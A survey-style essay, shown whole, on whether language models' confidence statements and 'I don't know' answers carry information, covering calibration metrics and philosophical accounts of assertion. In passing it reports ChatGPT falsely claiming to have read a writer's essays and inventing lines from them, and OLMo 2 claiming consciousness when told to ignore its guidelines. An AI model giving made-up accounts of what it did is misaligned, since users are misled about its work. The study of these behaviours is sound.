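# Do language models' statements about what they know tell us anything? Self-knowledge and calibration

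## What models say about their own knowledge, and how to measure what it tells us

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Models can also comment on how far to trust their answers. Asked for the year of a battle, a model may reply "1571", "1571, I'm 90% sure", "probably 1571" or "I don't know". Here, a *knowledge statement* means anything a model says about what it knows or how sure it is. The term is neutral because people disagree about whether such statements express anything the model knows.

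On a *deflationary* account, a model that writes "I'm 90% sure" is continuing a human linguistic practice it has learned, and has no belief or knowledge of its own to express. On a *realist* account, models have internal states that deserve names such as belief, credence or knowledge, and their statements can report those states. Whether the statements are useful is a separate question. A reader deciding whether to look up a date wants to know if answers marked "90% sure" are right more often than answers marked "probably", and we can find out by counting how often each kind is right, without settling what the model believes.

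Many users see only a model's text, because closed models often hide their probabilities and internal computations. These users can still see a stated confidence, which comes through the same text interface as the answer. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, point out that such a number could help people focus their limited checking time where it matters. They also ask whether it is anything "more than calibrated rhetoric".

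### The forms a knowledge statement takes

Numerical statements of confidence are the easiest to study, and researchers usually ask for them directly. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, had models attach a score between 0 and 1 to each answer. Researchers can ask for the number along with the question, or in a second exchange that shows the model its own answer. Meyer and colleagues asked some models for the probability that an answer was wrong and subtracted it from one. Equivalent requests can give different numbers even for the same answer, so the measurement depends partly on how the request is worded.

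Hedges such as "probably", "I think" and "fairly sure" have an order but no agreed numerical value, so researchers often give models a fixed list of labels to choose from. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used five labels running from "certain" to "no idea" and assigned each a probability in advance. They had first set each label's value to the accuracy of the answers given with it, but dropped this method as circular. If the value of "fairly confident" is defined by how often those answers are right, the label can never be miscalibrated.

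When a model says "I don't know", there is no answer to mark. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) therefore had models answer 1,000 four-option questions, then gave them the same questions with a fifth option for declining. They could then check whether a model had been right or wrong in the first round on each question it declined in the second. (The second prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, though all of them did.) Declining to answer is called *abstention*, and its meaning depends on the stakes. Ghosh and colleagues gave one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above two thirds. A pass from a model that maximised its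 expected score would therefore mean that its chance of being right was less than two thirds, which is a much weaker claim than "I have no idea".

Someone who replies "1571" without qualification implies that they know the answer. How informative this is depends on what they would have said if they were unsure. If a model hedges when it is likely to be wrong, the lack of a hedge is evidence that its answer is right, but it is no evidence at all if the model never hedges.

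### How a model produces its text

A model works in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and τ is a setting called the *temperature*. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At temperature 1 these become probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called *sampling*. It adds the token to the text and repeats the whole step. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "cat" above 0.85, while raising it to 2 reduces that probability to about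 0.5. Many experiments don't sample and always take the most probable token.

The model generates all of "1571, I'm 90% sure" by this sampling procedure, including the "90". This gives us two different numbers. The *token probability* is the probability with which the model sampled the digits of "1571", and the *verbal confidence* is the 90% it then wrote. Nothing in the sampling procedure forces them to agree.

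The probability a model gives to a token can differ from the probability that its answer is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) point out that a model can answer "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", which splits the probability between two wordings of the same answer. They avoid this by giving the model lettered options, so that each answer is a single token. They also show a model an answer it has proposed, ask whether the answer is true, and measure the probability of the reply "true", which they call P(True). P(IK), for "I know", is the probability the model predicts, before answering, that it will answer correctly. Another common method is to sample several answers and count how many agree.

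A model's *activations* are the numbers the network computes, layer by layer, as it turns the incoming text into output probabilities. Researchers can read and change them. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether the coming answer will be right, and it can show that the activations contain that signal. *Steering* means adding a chosen direction to the activations, which can show that changing them changes what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues, for instance, took a model's average activations over 25 questions on which it was confident, subtracted the average over 25 on which it was not, and added the difference back in while the model decided whether to answer.

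Training has two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model processes trillions of tokens and predicts the next one at each point. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that training then supplies the correct token, whatever the model guessed. The text comes largely from people, who often write "I'm not sure" and "almost certainly", so the model learns such phrases before anyone trains it to doubt anything in particular. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant, using worked examples or rewards for preferred replies. It can change how sure the model sounds while barely changing the share of answers it gets right.

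### Four questions about one sentence

Suppose a model writes "I'm 90% sure it was 1571". We can ask what the sentence means, what speech act it performs, whether it varies with the facts, and what causes it. People arguing about whether models "know what they know" often answer one of these questions and draw a conclusion about another.

On the surface, "I'm 90% sure the battle happened in 1571" describes the speaker's state of mind, but people also use it to say that there is a 90% chance the battle happened that year. Kadavath and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two requests. They ask a model whether a proposed answer is true, which is a question about the world even if the model proposed the answer itself. They also ask whether the model can answer a given question, which is about the model.

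The act is what someone does by saying the words. A speaker can use "I'm not sure" to warn a listener, soften a contradiction, or decline responsibility for the outcome. In an experiment, the act may be mere compliance. Steyvers and colleagues constrained the output so that the confidence field had to contain a number, so we learn nothing from the fact that the model gave one, though we may learn a lot from its value.

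A model's statement about its own knowledge is *informative* if answers accompanied by that statement are more or less likely to be right than answers without it. Researchers can test this statistically, without a theory of the model's mind, by asking questions with known answers and recording the model's answers and statements.

The cause of a model's statement about its own knowledge is whatever in the model or its input made it produce those words. It might be an internal state that tracks whether the answer is right. It might equally be a feature of the question, such as an obscure subject, or post-training that made a stock phrase common.

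Human examples show that whether a statement of confidence predicts accuracy is a separate question from whether it describes what the speaker feels. Suppose a station clerk follows a manual that requires adding "I'm not certain, please check" to every answer about trains after midnight, because that timetable often changes. The words are informative, since answers that come with them are wrong more often. Yet the clerk says them because of the manual and may feel no uncertainty at all. A gambler who says "I'm sure about this one" may really feel strongly certain, but that feeling may have no connection with which horse wins.

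In the dispute between deflationists and realists, a *report* is a statement about a state of the speaker that the speaker makes because of being in that state. By this definition, the gambler's statement is a report and the clerk's is not, although only the clerk's is worth acting on. A further question about causes is whether a model has *privileged access*, meaning an advantage in judging its own states over outsiders who hold the same public information. Good statistics alone cannot establish this, as Kadavath and colleagues concede in a footnote. A model trained to predict which questions it can answer might be learning how hard each question is in general, which an outsider could learn too.

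### Calibration and discrimination

The statistical question has the best-developed tools, most of which come from weather forecasting, medicine and psychology. They all start with a list of answers, each marked right or wrong and paired with a confidence level.

Answers need to be marked carefully, because a right answer marked wrong, with high confidence beside it, looks exactly like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues found that automatic matching had marked "Hazell" wrong where the answer key had "James Hazell"; checking by hand raised one model's accuracy from 86% to 91%. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) had to give up a headline result from earlier versions of the study, that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. The automatic marker had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it failed on answers inside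 longer sentences. After correction, the pattern weakened on one set of questions and vanished on the other.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the answers given 80%, 80% should be right, and likewise for every other value:

P(right | confidence = p) = p

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. One sorts the N answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers nₘ in the bin:

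ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

A score of zero means perfect calibration. The score depends somewhat on the choice of bins, which varies between papers. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Steyvers and colleagues use ten bins of equal width.

A well-known weakness of calibration tests is that a forecaster can pass them without any expertise. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster announces a 100% chance of rain before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another announces 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella. Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 proof by Foster and Vohra that some procedures generate calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, without using any knowledge of meteorology.

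What the second forecaster lacks is *discrimination*, the power of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever numbers it uses. Its standard measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves along the scale. The area has a simpler reading. Take every pair made of one right and one wrong answer, and count the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence:

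AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ · tied pairs) / all pairs

As *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes, a signal with no discrimination scores 0.5 because ties get half credit. A perfect signal scores 1. AUROC depends only on order, so squeezing all of a model's numbers into the range from 90% to 99% leaves it unchanged as long as no two of them change order or become equal. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because a model's stated numbers are often too high or too low but may still rank its answers well.

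The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, responds to both properties. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence cᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. The score has a property that ECE lacks. If an answer has a true probability p of being right and the model states c, the expected score is

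p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on c, and the first is smallest when c equals p, so the best strategy is to state the true probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *strictly proper*.

The same algebra, applied to groups of answers with equal confidence, splits the Brier score in two. Foster and Hart describe a forecaster as sorting days into bins and labeling each bin with a probability. The *calibration score* is the average squared distance between each bin's label and the average outcome in that bin. The *refinement score* is the average variance of outcomes within the bins, which is low when each bin holds cases of the same kind. The Brier score is the sum of the two. Changing the labels doesn't change the refinement score, as long as different bins keep different labels.

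Measuring calibration alone can hide a decline in a classifier's overall performance. *Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) re-examined a method for correcting image classifiers' probabilities that earlier work had praised for its low calibration error. On a standard set of small photographs, the method cut the miscalibration part of the Brier score to about a seventh of its original value. But it also merged so many distinct predictions that accuracy fell from 95% to 89% and the total Brier score more than doubled.

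### Likelihood ratio and mutual information

Neither ECE nor AUROC tells a listener how far to revise an opinion on hearing a particular statement. The *likelihood ratio* does. For a statement s it compares how often the model produces s when its answer is right with how often it does so when the answer is wrong:

LR(s) = P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is right after hearing s are the odds before hearing it multiplied by this ratio. A statement with a ratio of 1 is uninformative because it leaves the odds unchanged. The calculation doesn't use the numerical value of s, so it works as well for "probably", "I don't know" or a bare answer as it does for "90%".

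*Mutual information* averages over all the statements a model makes. It is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, less the uncertainty that remains after one has heard the statement:

I(right; s) = H(right) − H(right | s)

H is *entropy*, measured in bits. For an event with probability p it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) proposes measuring how well people judge their own decisions by mutual information, the amount by which knowing their confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether they were right. In its example, a volunteer judged which way a briefly flashed pattern leaned and got 855 of 998 trials right, so the initial uncertainty, H(right), was 0.593 bits. The volunteer was right in 415 of 420 trials when more confident and 440 of 578 when less confident. Knowing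 the confidence removed 0.094 bits, about a sixth of the uncertainty. Cacioli applies the same fraction, mutual information divided by H(right), to the probabilities that language models give their answers. With few questions the estimate is too high, because it includes chance patterns. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidence values among the answers many times and subtracting the estimate obtained from the shuffled data.

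### Two models with the same score

An invented example, adapted from a tidier one by Cacioli, shows how the measures compare. Two models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 60 right.

Model A attaches "60%" to every answer. Model B attaches "99%" to 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and "90%" to the other 50, 15 of which are right.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
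| Model A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Model B, as stated | 0.345 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.30 bits |
| Model B, relabelled | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.30 bits |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It gives every answer the same confidence, so every pair of a right and a wrong answer is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Someone who already knows that the model gets 60% of such questions right learns nothing more from its stated confidence.

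Model B is badly overconfident. Its "99%" answers are right 90% of the time and its "90%" answers 30% of the time, so the ECE is ½ · 0.09 + ½ · 0.60 = 0.345. But its stated confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones well. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher number in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and 750 are ties. Counting ties as half, the score is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.81. The stated confidence provides 0.30 of a possible 0.97 bits of information about whether an answer is right. That removes about 30% of the uncertainty, nearly twice the fraction that Dayan's volunteer achieved.

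The likelihood ratios show how much each stated confidence should change a listener's estimate that an answer is right. Model B attaches "99%" to 45 of its 60 right answers and to 5 of its 40 wrong ones, so the ratio is 0.75 / 0.125 = 6. The odds of a right answer are 60 to 40, or 1.5, before the listener hears the stated confidence. After "99%" they rise to 1.5 × 6 = 9, which is a probability of 90%. For "90%" the ratio is 0.25 / 0.875, or about 0.29, and the probability drops from 60% to 30%, so an answer Model B marks "90%" is probably wrong.

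A listener who has kept a record can use this by reading "99%" as 90% and "90%" as 30%. The relabelling reduces the calibration part of the Brier score from 0.18 to zero and leaves the refinement part, 0.15, which is well below Model A's 0.24. No relabelling helps Model A, which has only one bin. A listener can also start without the full record. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the same forecast was given achieves the same improvement in the long run, whatever the sequence of events.

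Calibration still matters. A newcomer who takes Model B's stated confidence at face value fares worse than one who does the same with Model A, as the Brier scores of 0.33 and 0.24 show. A newcomer who skips checking whenever confidence is above 80% would accept all 100 of Model B's answers, 40 of them wrong. Model B's statements do contain information, but a listener needs a record of the model's past accuracy to use it.

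The likelihood ratio also doesn't depend on how the statement is worded. Suppose Model B had responded "I don't know" to the second group of 50 questions, and got the same 15 right when a researcher forced it to answer. "I don't know" would then have the same likelihood ratio, 0.29, that "90%" had. Although "I don't know" sounds modest and "90%" sounds confident, they would give the same evidence about whether this model's answer is right.

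Coarse bins, on the other hand, can destroy information. With bins a tenth wide, Model B's 90% and 99% fall in the same bin. The ECE stays at 0.345 because both numbers are too high, but the mutual information computed from that single bin is zero. The AUROC is unaffected because it uses the raw numbers.

Real models can resemble Model A. Ghosh and colleagues describe a case in which verbal confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the average accuracy. Agreement among sampled answers had a worse ECE but separated correct answers from incorrect ones considerably better.

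### Which questions, and which listener

Model B's 0.30 bits depend on the questions in the test. Suppose that the first 50 questions asked for capital cities and the other 50 for the dates of minor battles, and that the model attached "99%" to every capital and "90%" to every date. Within either group its stated confidence never changes, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the information is zero. All of the discrimination comes from mixing the two groups, and a different mixture would give a different figure. If a model answers every question correctly, the information is also zero, because there is no uncertainty for its statements to remove. An AUROC is therefore of little use without a description of the questions behind it.

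Listeners differ too. Someone who knows that this model gets nine capitals in ten right and three battle dates in ten learns nothing from "99%", having already drawn the conclusion from the topic. Someone who cannot tell an easy question from a hard one learns a good deal. If k stands for what the listener already knows, the quantity that matters is the information the statement adds to it:

I(right; s | k) = H(right | k) − H(right | k, s)

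This is 0.30 bits for the listener who knows nothing about the model's strengths and zero for the well-informed listener, although both read the same words.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, showed this on a larger scale with a simulation. They gave each of 100,000 questions a random difficulty d between 0 and 1 and generated ten answers to each, every answer having a 1 − d chance of being right. They then scored a confidence signal that output 1 − d without looking at the answers. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC 0.83, which are better than many real systems achieve. Xia and colleagues conclude that a signal that ignores the answer is uninformative in practice, but that is too strong as a general claim. The signal is very informative to a listener who doesn't know which questions are hard. It is useless for picking the best of ten answers to one question, because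 all ten receive the same number, and it adds nothing for a listener who can judge difficulty unaided.

The same distinction matters when we ask what causes a model's statement. If a model's confidence reflects only how hard a question is for everyone, an outsider who saw the question could do just as well, and the model's success would not show privileged access. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for difficulty when they modelled the decision to abstain. They ran GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 20 times on each question with the options shuffled and used the share of right answers to measure the question's difficulty. They then included this measure alongside the model's own confidence to see how much the confidence still explained.

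## The deflationary reading: moves in a linguistic practice

Long before machines could produce the words "I know", philosophers doubted that they describe the speaker's mind. Much of what deflationists now say about language models comes from J. L. Austin, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom. All three were writing about people, so their arguments do not depend on the speaker having no mind.

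### "I know" and "I don't know" in human speech

In "Other Minds" (1946), Austin compared "I know" with "I promise". Both "I fully intend to come" and "I promise to come" tell you about the speaker's plans, but the promise also binds the speaker, so you may complain if they stay away. Austin thought that "I know" similarly goes beyond "I'm quite sure". In saying it, he wrote, "I give others my authority for saying that 'S is P'". It does not describe a stronger feeling than being quite sure, because there isn't one. Listeners can pass the speaker's authority on and say that they know too, at second hand. They can also ask "How do you know?", and the speaker then owes them credentials. Someone who claims to know that there is a bittern at the bottom of the garden might answer that they grew up in the fens.

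On this account, a speaker who says "I don't know" is declining to vouch for an answer and warning the listener not to rely on them for one. The speaker may still have a strong hunch. For example, a doctor who thinks a mole is harmless may say "I don't know" until the lab results come back.

The comparison has limits, because saying "I promise" in the right circumstances makes a promise, but saying "I know" doesn't make anyone know anything. The philosopher Peter Geach also objected to theories of this type on the grounds that words keep their meaning in sentences where nobody performs the act. For example, someone who says "If I don't know by noon, ring the museum" is neither giving nor withholding their word. "I know" can therefore have a descriptive meaning as well as the use Austin identified.

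In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a child falls and cries, and adults teach the child to say "It hurts" instead. The child uses the words to express pain, without inspecting an inner state. Philosophers call such utterances *avowals*. "I don't know" can also work this way, replacing a shrug or a blank look, and we don't normally ask people how they found out that they had no idea. An avowal can tell a listener a good deal, as a cry does, even though it doesn't describe anything and so isn't a report.

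In *On Certainty*, a set of late notes published in 1969, Wittgenstein complains that people take "I know" to name a state that guarantees the fact, and forget the expression "I thought I knew". A speaker's assurance doesn't settle whether they know. People say "I know" when they are ready to give compelling grounds, and by the same reasoning, saying "I don't know" tells others that the speaker has no such grounds. Others can sometimes show that the speaker is wrong, for example when a witness who says they don't know a number plate picks it out of a list.

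The *Investigations* also contains a remark that bears on stated confidence: "One can mistrust one's own senses, but not one's own belief." A speaker can't easily treat their own belief about rain as an instrument reading and wonder how reliable it is. Other people can, and researchers do this when they test someone's calibration.

Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) treats assertion as a move in a game in which the players keep score on one another. Someone who asserts that the battle took place in 1571 undertakes a commitment to defend the claim and licenses others to use it as a premise. The other players track what the speaker is committed to and whether the speaker is entitled to it. If I say that Ann knows the date was 1571, I attribute both a commitment and an entitlement to her, and I undertake the same commitment myself. On this analysis, I have described Ann's position in the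 game rather than a special state of her mind. If she says "I don't know", she declines the commitment and gives others no claim to use as a premise.

Brandom contrasts human speakers with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but it asserts nothing, because it doesn't understand what follows from a thing's being red, for instance that the thing is coloured and isn't green.

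Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this picture to language models. In Fenoglio's account, people decide whether a model's output is correct, bear the responsibility for using it, and give it whatever standing it has. Fenoglio argues that no experiment could show that a model had undertaken a commitment, because undertaking one means occupying a position in a practice, not having a capability that a test could detect. But Fenoglio grants that a model might "produce reliable self-reports" without committing itself to anything. Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, similarly distinguishes *norm-sensitivity*, the ability to track and adapt to the norms of a language, from *norm-responsibility*, the ability to own a commitment and answer for it. Leighton credits models with a great deal of the first and none of the second.

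Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that assertions always create commitments, so either chatbots do not really speak or we must broaden our idea of responsibility. In Austin's terms, a user who repeats a chatbot's "I know" to others may find that nobody gave their word for it.

### Whether the words mean anything

The most sweeping deflationary argument is that a model's "I don't know" has no meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach this conclusion from the premises that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

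They support the first premise with cases of ambiguity. Sita believes that an animal is stuck in the window and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. On their interpretation, what she said is true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what she said, even though the obvious interpretation was different. They then argue that any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something about its producer must determine which one it belongs to. The intention need not be conscious. The speaker only needs to have a concept of the animal that explains the choice of word.

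They base the second premise on how models work. The software cuts text into tokens by frequency, not meaning, and the network learns to predict the next token. Engineers also train similar networks on proteins and brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that anything inside the network marks its data as language. They add that "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about.

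That last point is true only at the network's first step. Later layers change each token's vector according to the text before it, so "bat" produces different activations after a passage about caves than after one about cricket. Whether any activation amounts to a concept is part of the dispute over whether models have beliefs, but a network that separates the two uses has some of the information it supposedly lacked.

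A thought experiment in the same paper also fails, because the statistics of a text depend on what its words mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would come out the same, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. But suppose that people are right more often when they are certain than when they are guessing. If "certain" and "guessing" swapped meanings, "I'm certain" would appear beside more mistakes, and a model could learn the new pattern. By holding the statistics fixed, Hattiangadi and Schoubye rule out the way meaning affects the model.

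The first premise has opponents too. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that a word can get its reference from its history in a community. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy, who had never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The claim is false, but when she repeats it she is still talking about Peano. A model might inherit the reference of "Peano" from its training text in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that a speaker has to intend to borrow a name. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference.

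Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the demand that meaningful language have intentions behind it. They call meaning "a low bar". They argue that even people produce language largely through social conventions and mechanical processing, and that their words can differ from what they have in mind. In one of their examples, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. When it offered to pick out the strongest, she asked "How will you know?" It answered that it would know by reading them, as an editor would. It then praised an essay it had not retrieved, and later quoted lines she had never written. We can call its answer about how it would know false only if the sentence has its ordinary meaning.

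Stone and Stojnić have the stronger argument, since it is hard to complain that chatbots make things up without treating their sentences as true or false. But which side is right makes little difference to whether knowledge statements are useful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say that readers can gain knowledge from outputs by giving them an *ersatz meaning*, that is, by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. This pretence is enough for a calibration test, which needs someone to read "90%" as a probability. Computing a likelihood ratio requires even less, since we only have to tell one string of characters from another.

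### Whether the model asserts anything

People can produce a meaningful sentence without asserting it, for example when they test a microphone. A deflationist can therefore accept that a model's "I don't know" has a meaning and still deny that the model has claimed anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for assertion. The system's outputs must have a descriptive function, which is roughly the function of being true or informative. The system must also be open to sanction by those it interacts with, because assertion is a social practice with norms. A model that has only been pretrained fails the first requirement, since the only function of its outputs is to be probable. Butlin and Viebahn allow that fine-tuning for correctness may supply a descriptive function, but argue that the fine-tuned model still cannot be sanctioned.

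In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) say that sanction, on this view, requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker be sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. Users do keep track of which chatbots are reliable, and training on human ratings arguably makes a model sensitive to such judgments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so losing credibility would not be bad for them. They compare chatbots to a thermometer with a complaint button, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints but still doesn't seem to be asserting the temperature.

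Williams and Bayne give weight to this objection and to the objections that models lack understanding, beliefs and intentions, and a grasp of other minds. But they also see a good case that chatbots make assertions. Chatbots are partly meant to be informative. A false sentence counts as an error in an answer but not in a short story, which suggests that chatbots do different things with words. Advanced chatbots also defend, explain and withdraw their claims when users challenge them. Williams and Bayne therefore have to either explain why chatbots only seem to make assertions or answer all the objections.

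Williams and Bayne propose a category of *proto-assertion*, which they illustrate with a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day. She has some of the abilities that assertion requires, but only in part. They suggest that chatbots are in a comparable position, though with a different mix of abilities. They reject the view that a chatbot speaks for someone else, as a child sent out for flour speaks for her father, because a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody to speak for.

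This compromise is plausible for chatbots in general but is little help in judging any particular sentence. Suppose developers reward a model for giving correct dates, but nobody scores the "I'm 90% sure" that comes with them. The date then has a descriptive function, but the statement of confidence may not. Butlin and Viebahn's first requirement therefore has to be checked separately for a model's statements about what it knows, and the result will depend on what training rewarded.

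Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, gives a different argument that language models can't assert anything. To assert something is to intend to cause a belief in a listener, partly by getting the listener to recognise that intention. This requires some understanding of how mental states cause one another. Tiehen follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in holding that standard language models cannot learn about causes, because they learn only from statistical associations. In old church records from Murcia in Spain, for instance, rain was more likely after the church had prayed for it. We can't tell from this association alone whether prayer brought rain, or whether droughts led to prayer and also tended to end in rain.

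Tiehen takes Pearl's view for granted, and this assumption is the weakest part of the argument. The Murcia example concerns a record of only prayers and rainfall, but models also train on text in which people explain causes and describe experiments. A reader who has never run an experiment can learn from such text that prayer does not bring rain, and it is unclear why a model could not.

Butlin and Viebahn's argument is stronger. If assertion requires a speaker with something to lose, current models probably make no assertions about what they do or don't know. But that conclusion depends on only one of the three conditions on sanction, which concerns the model's interests and has no bearing on whether its statements about what it knows correlate with correct answers.

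### Whose knowledge the character claims

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds describe the "I" in a chatbot's answers as a character that the model plays, with no true voice of the model behind it. Pretraining enables a model to continue the lines of almost any character. Prompts and post-training then lead it to continue the lines of a helpful assistant, and on their view "I don't know" is one of those lines.

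They illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it picks an object and then answers questions about it. A model can write that it has thought of something, answer the questions consistently and name an object at the end. But if the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that fits all the same answers. The model need not have chosen an object at the start, in which case a line such as "I know what it is" would not have described a choice it had made.

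Their account of factual mistakes undermines models' statements about what they know less than it may seem to. They imagine a model trained on text from 2021 that names France as the current football world champions, although Argentina won in 2022. They say the model does not literally believe this but is playing a person who is well informed as of 2021. But the character is still wrong where the training text is out of date. What a character gets right depends on what the model can supply, much as an actor improvising a quiz champion can give only the answers the actor can think of.

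To play an assistant who admits ignorance at the right moments, a model needs some signal, from the question or from its own processing, of when its answer is likely to be wrong. (Shanahan later argued with Iulia Comșa that some self-descriptions by models could count as introspection, if the state described helps to cause the description.) The role-play view therefore gives no reason to expect a model's statements about what it knows to be arbitrary, but it does give a reason to expect them to change with the part. A model writing as a medieval monk may say "I don't know" to a question about America that it would normally get right, so its accuracy as an assistant is a poor guide to how far to trust what the monk says.

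In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) uses a related idea to explain how people learn from chatbots. Mallory accepts that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless, and says that users make believe the chatbot is speaking. People can still learn about the real world through make-believe. If you hear that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine a boot and learn where the town is. Mallory compares this use of chatbots with the use of scientific instruments.

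Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, in *Chatbot apologies*, describe a limit to treating a chatbot's output as make-believe speech. Users who treat its sentence as an assertion may learn something about the world, but they gain nothing similar from treating "I apologize" as an apology, because the point of an apology lies in what the speaker does. Austin compared "I know" to "I promise". To the extent that the two are alike, a make-believe "I know" is worth no more than a make-believe apology, but it can still be as useful as a make-believe assertion to the extent that it shows the answer beside it is likely to be right.

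### Where self-descriptions come from

If a model's words about itself come from its training text, they may be evidence only about that text. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) tests this idea by tracing such sentences back to their source. She sets two conditions that a machine's statement must meet to count as evidence for the state it describes. Under the *reference condition*, the word "I" must refer to the system that produces the statement. Under the *causation condition*, the state must help cause the statement. A tape of someone saying "It's raining" fails the second condition because today's weather has no effect on the tape, though the weather may have prompted the original remark.

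The study used two families of models, Pythia and OLMo 2, whose developers have published their training text and many *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during training. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a collection of text from before transcripts of AI assistants were common. OLMo 2 was trained on more recent text that includes some such transcripts. Šekrst examined 66 checkpoints from pretraining and three versions of OLMo 2 from post-training, and collected about 90,000 continuations. One part of the test put ten statements about inner life, such as "I am conscious", into five settings, including a plain question, a story about a chatbot, and a prompt that first told the model it had no inner life.

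Pythia failed the reference condition. Only 62 of 42,500 continuations from its smaller version described the speaker as an AI, and all 62 turned out to be accidental. The finished version of OLMo 2 did speak as an AI, but inconsistently. It denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question, but claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day 24 times out of 25, including details such as a walk by a river.

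Šekrst also counted phrases in four bodies of text: the Pile; Dolma, a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text; the example dialogues used in OLMo 2's first stage of post-training; and the pairs of better and worse answers used in the next stage. The figures are occurrences per billion tokens.

| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
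| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

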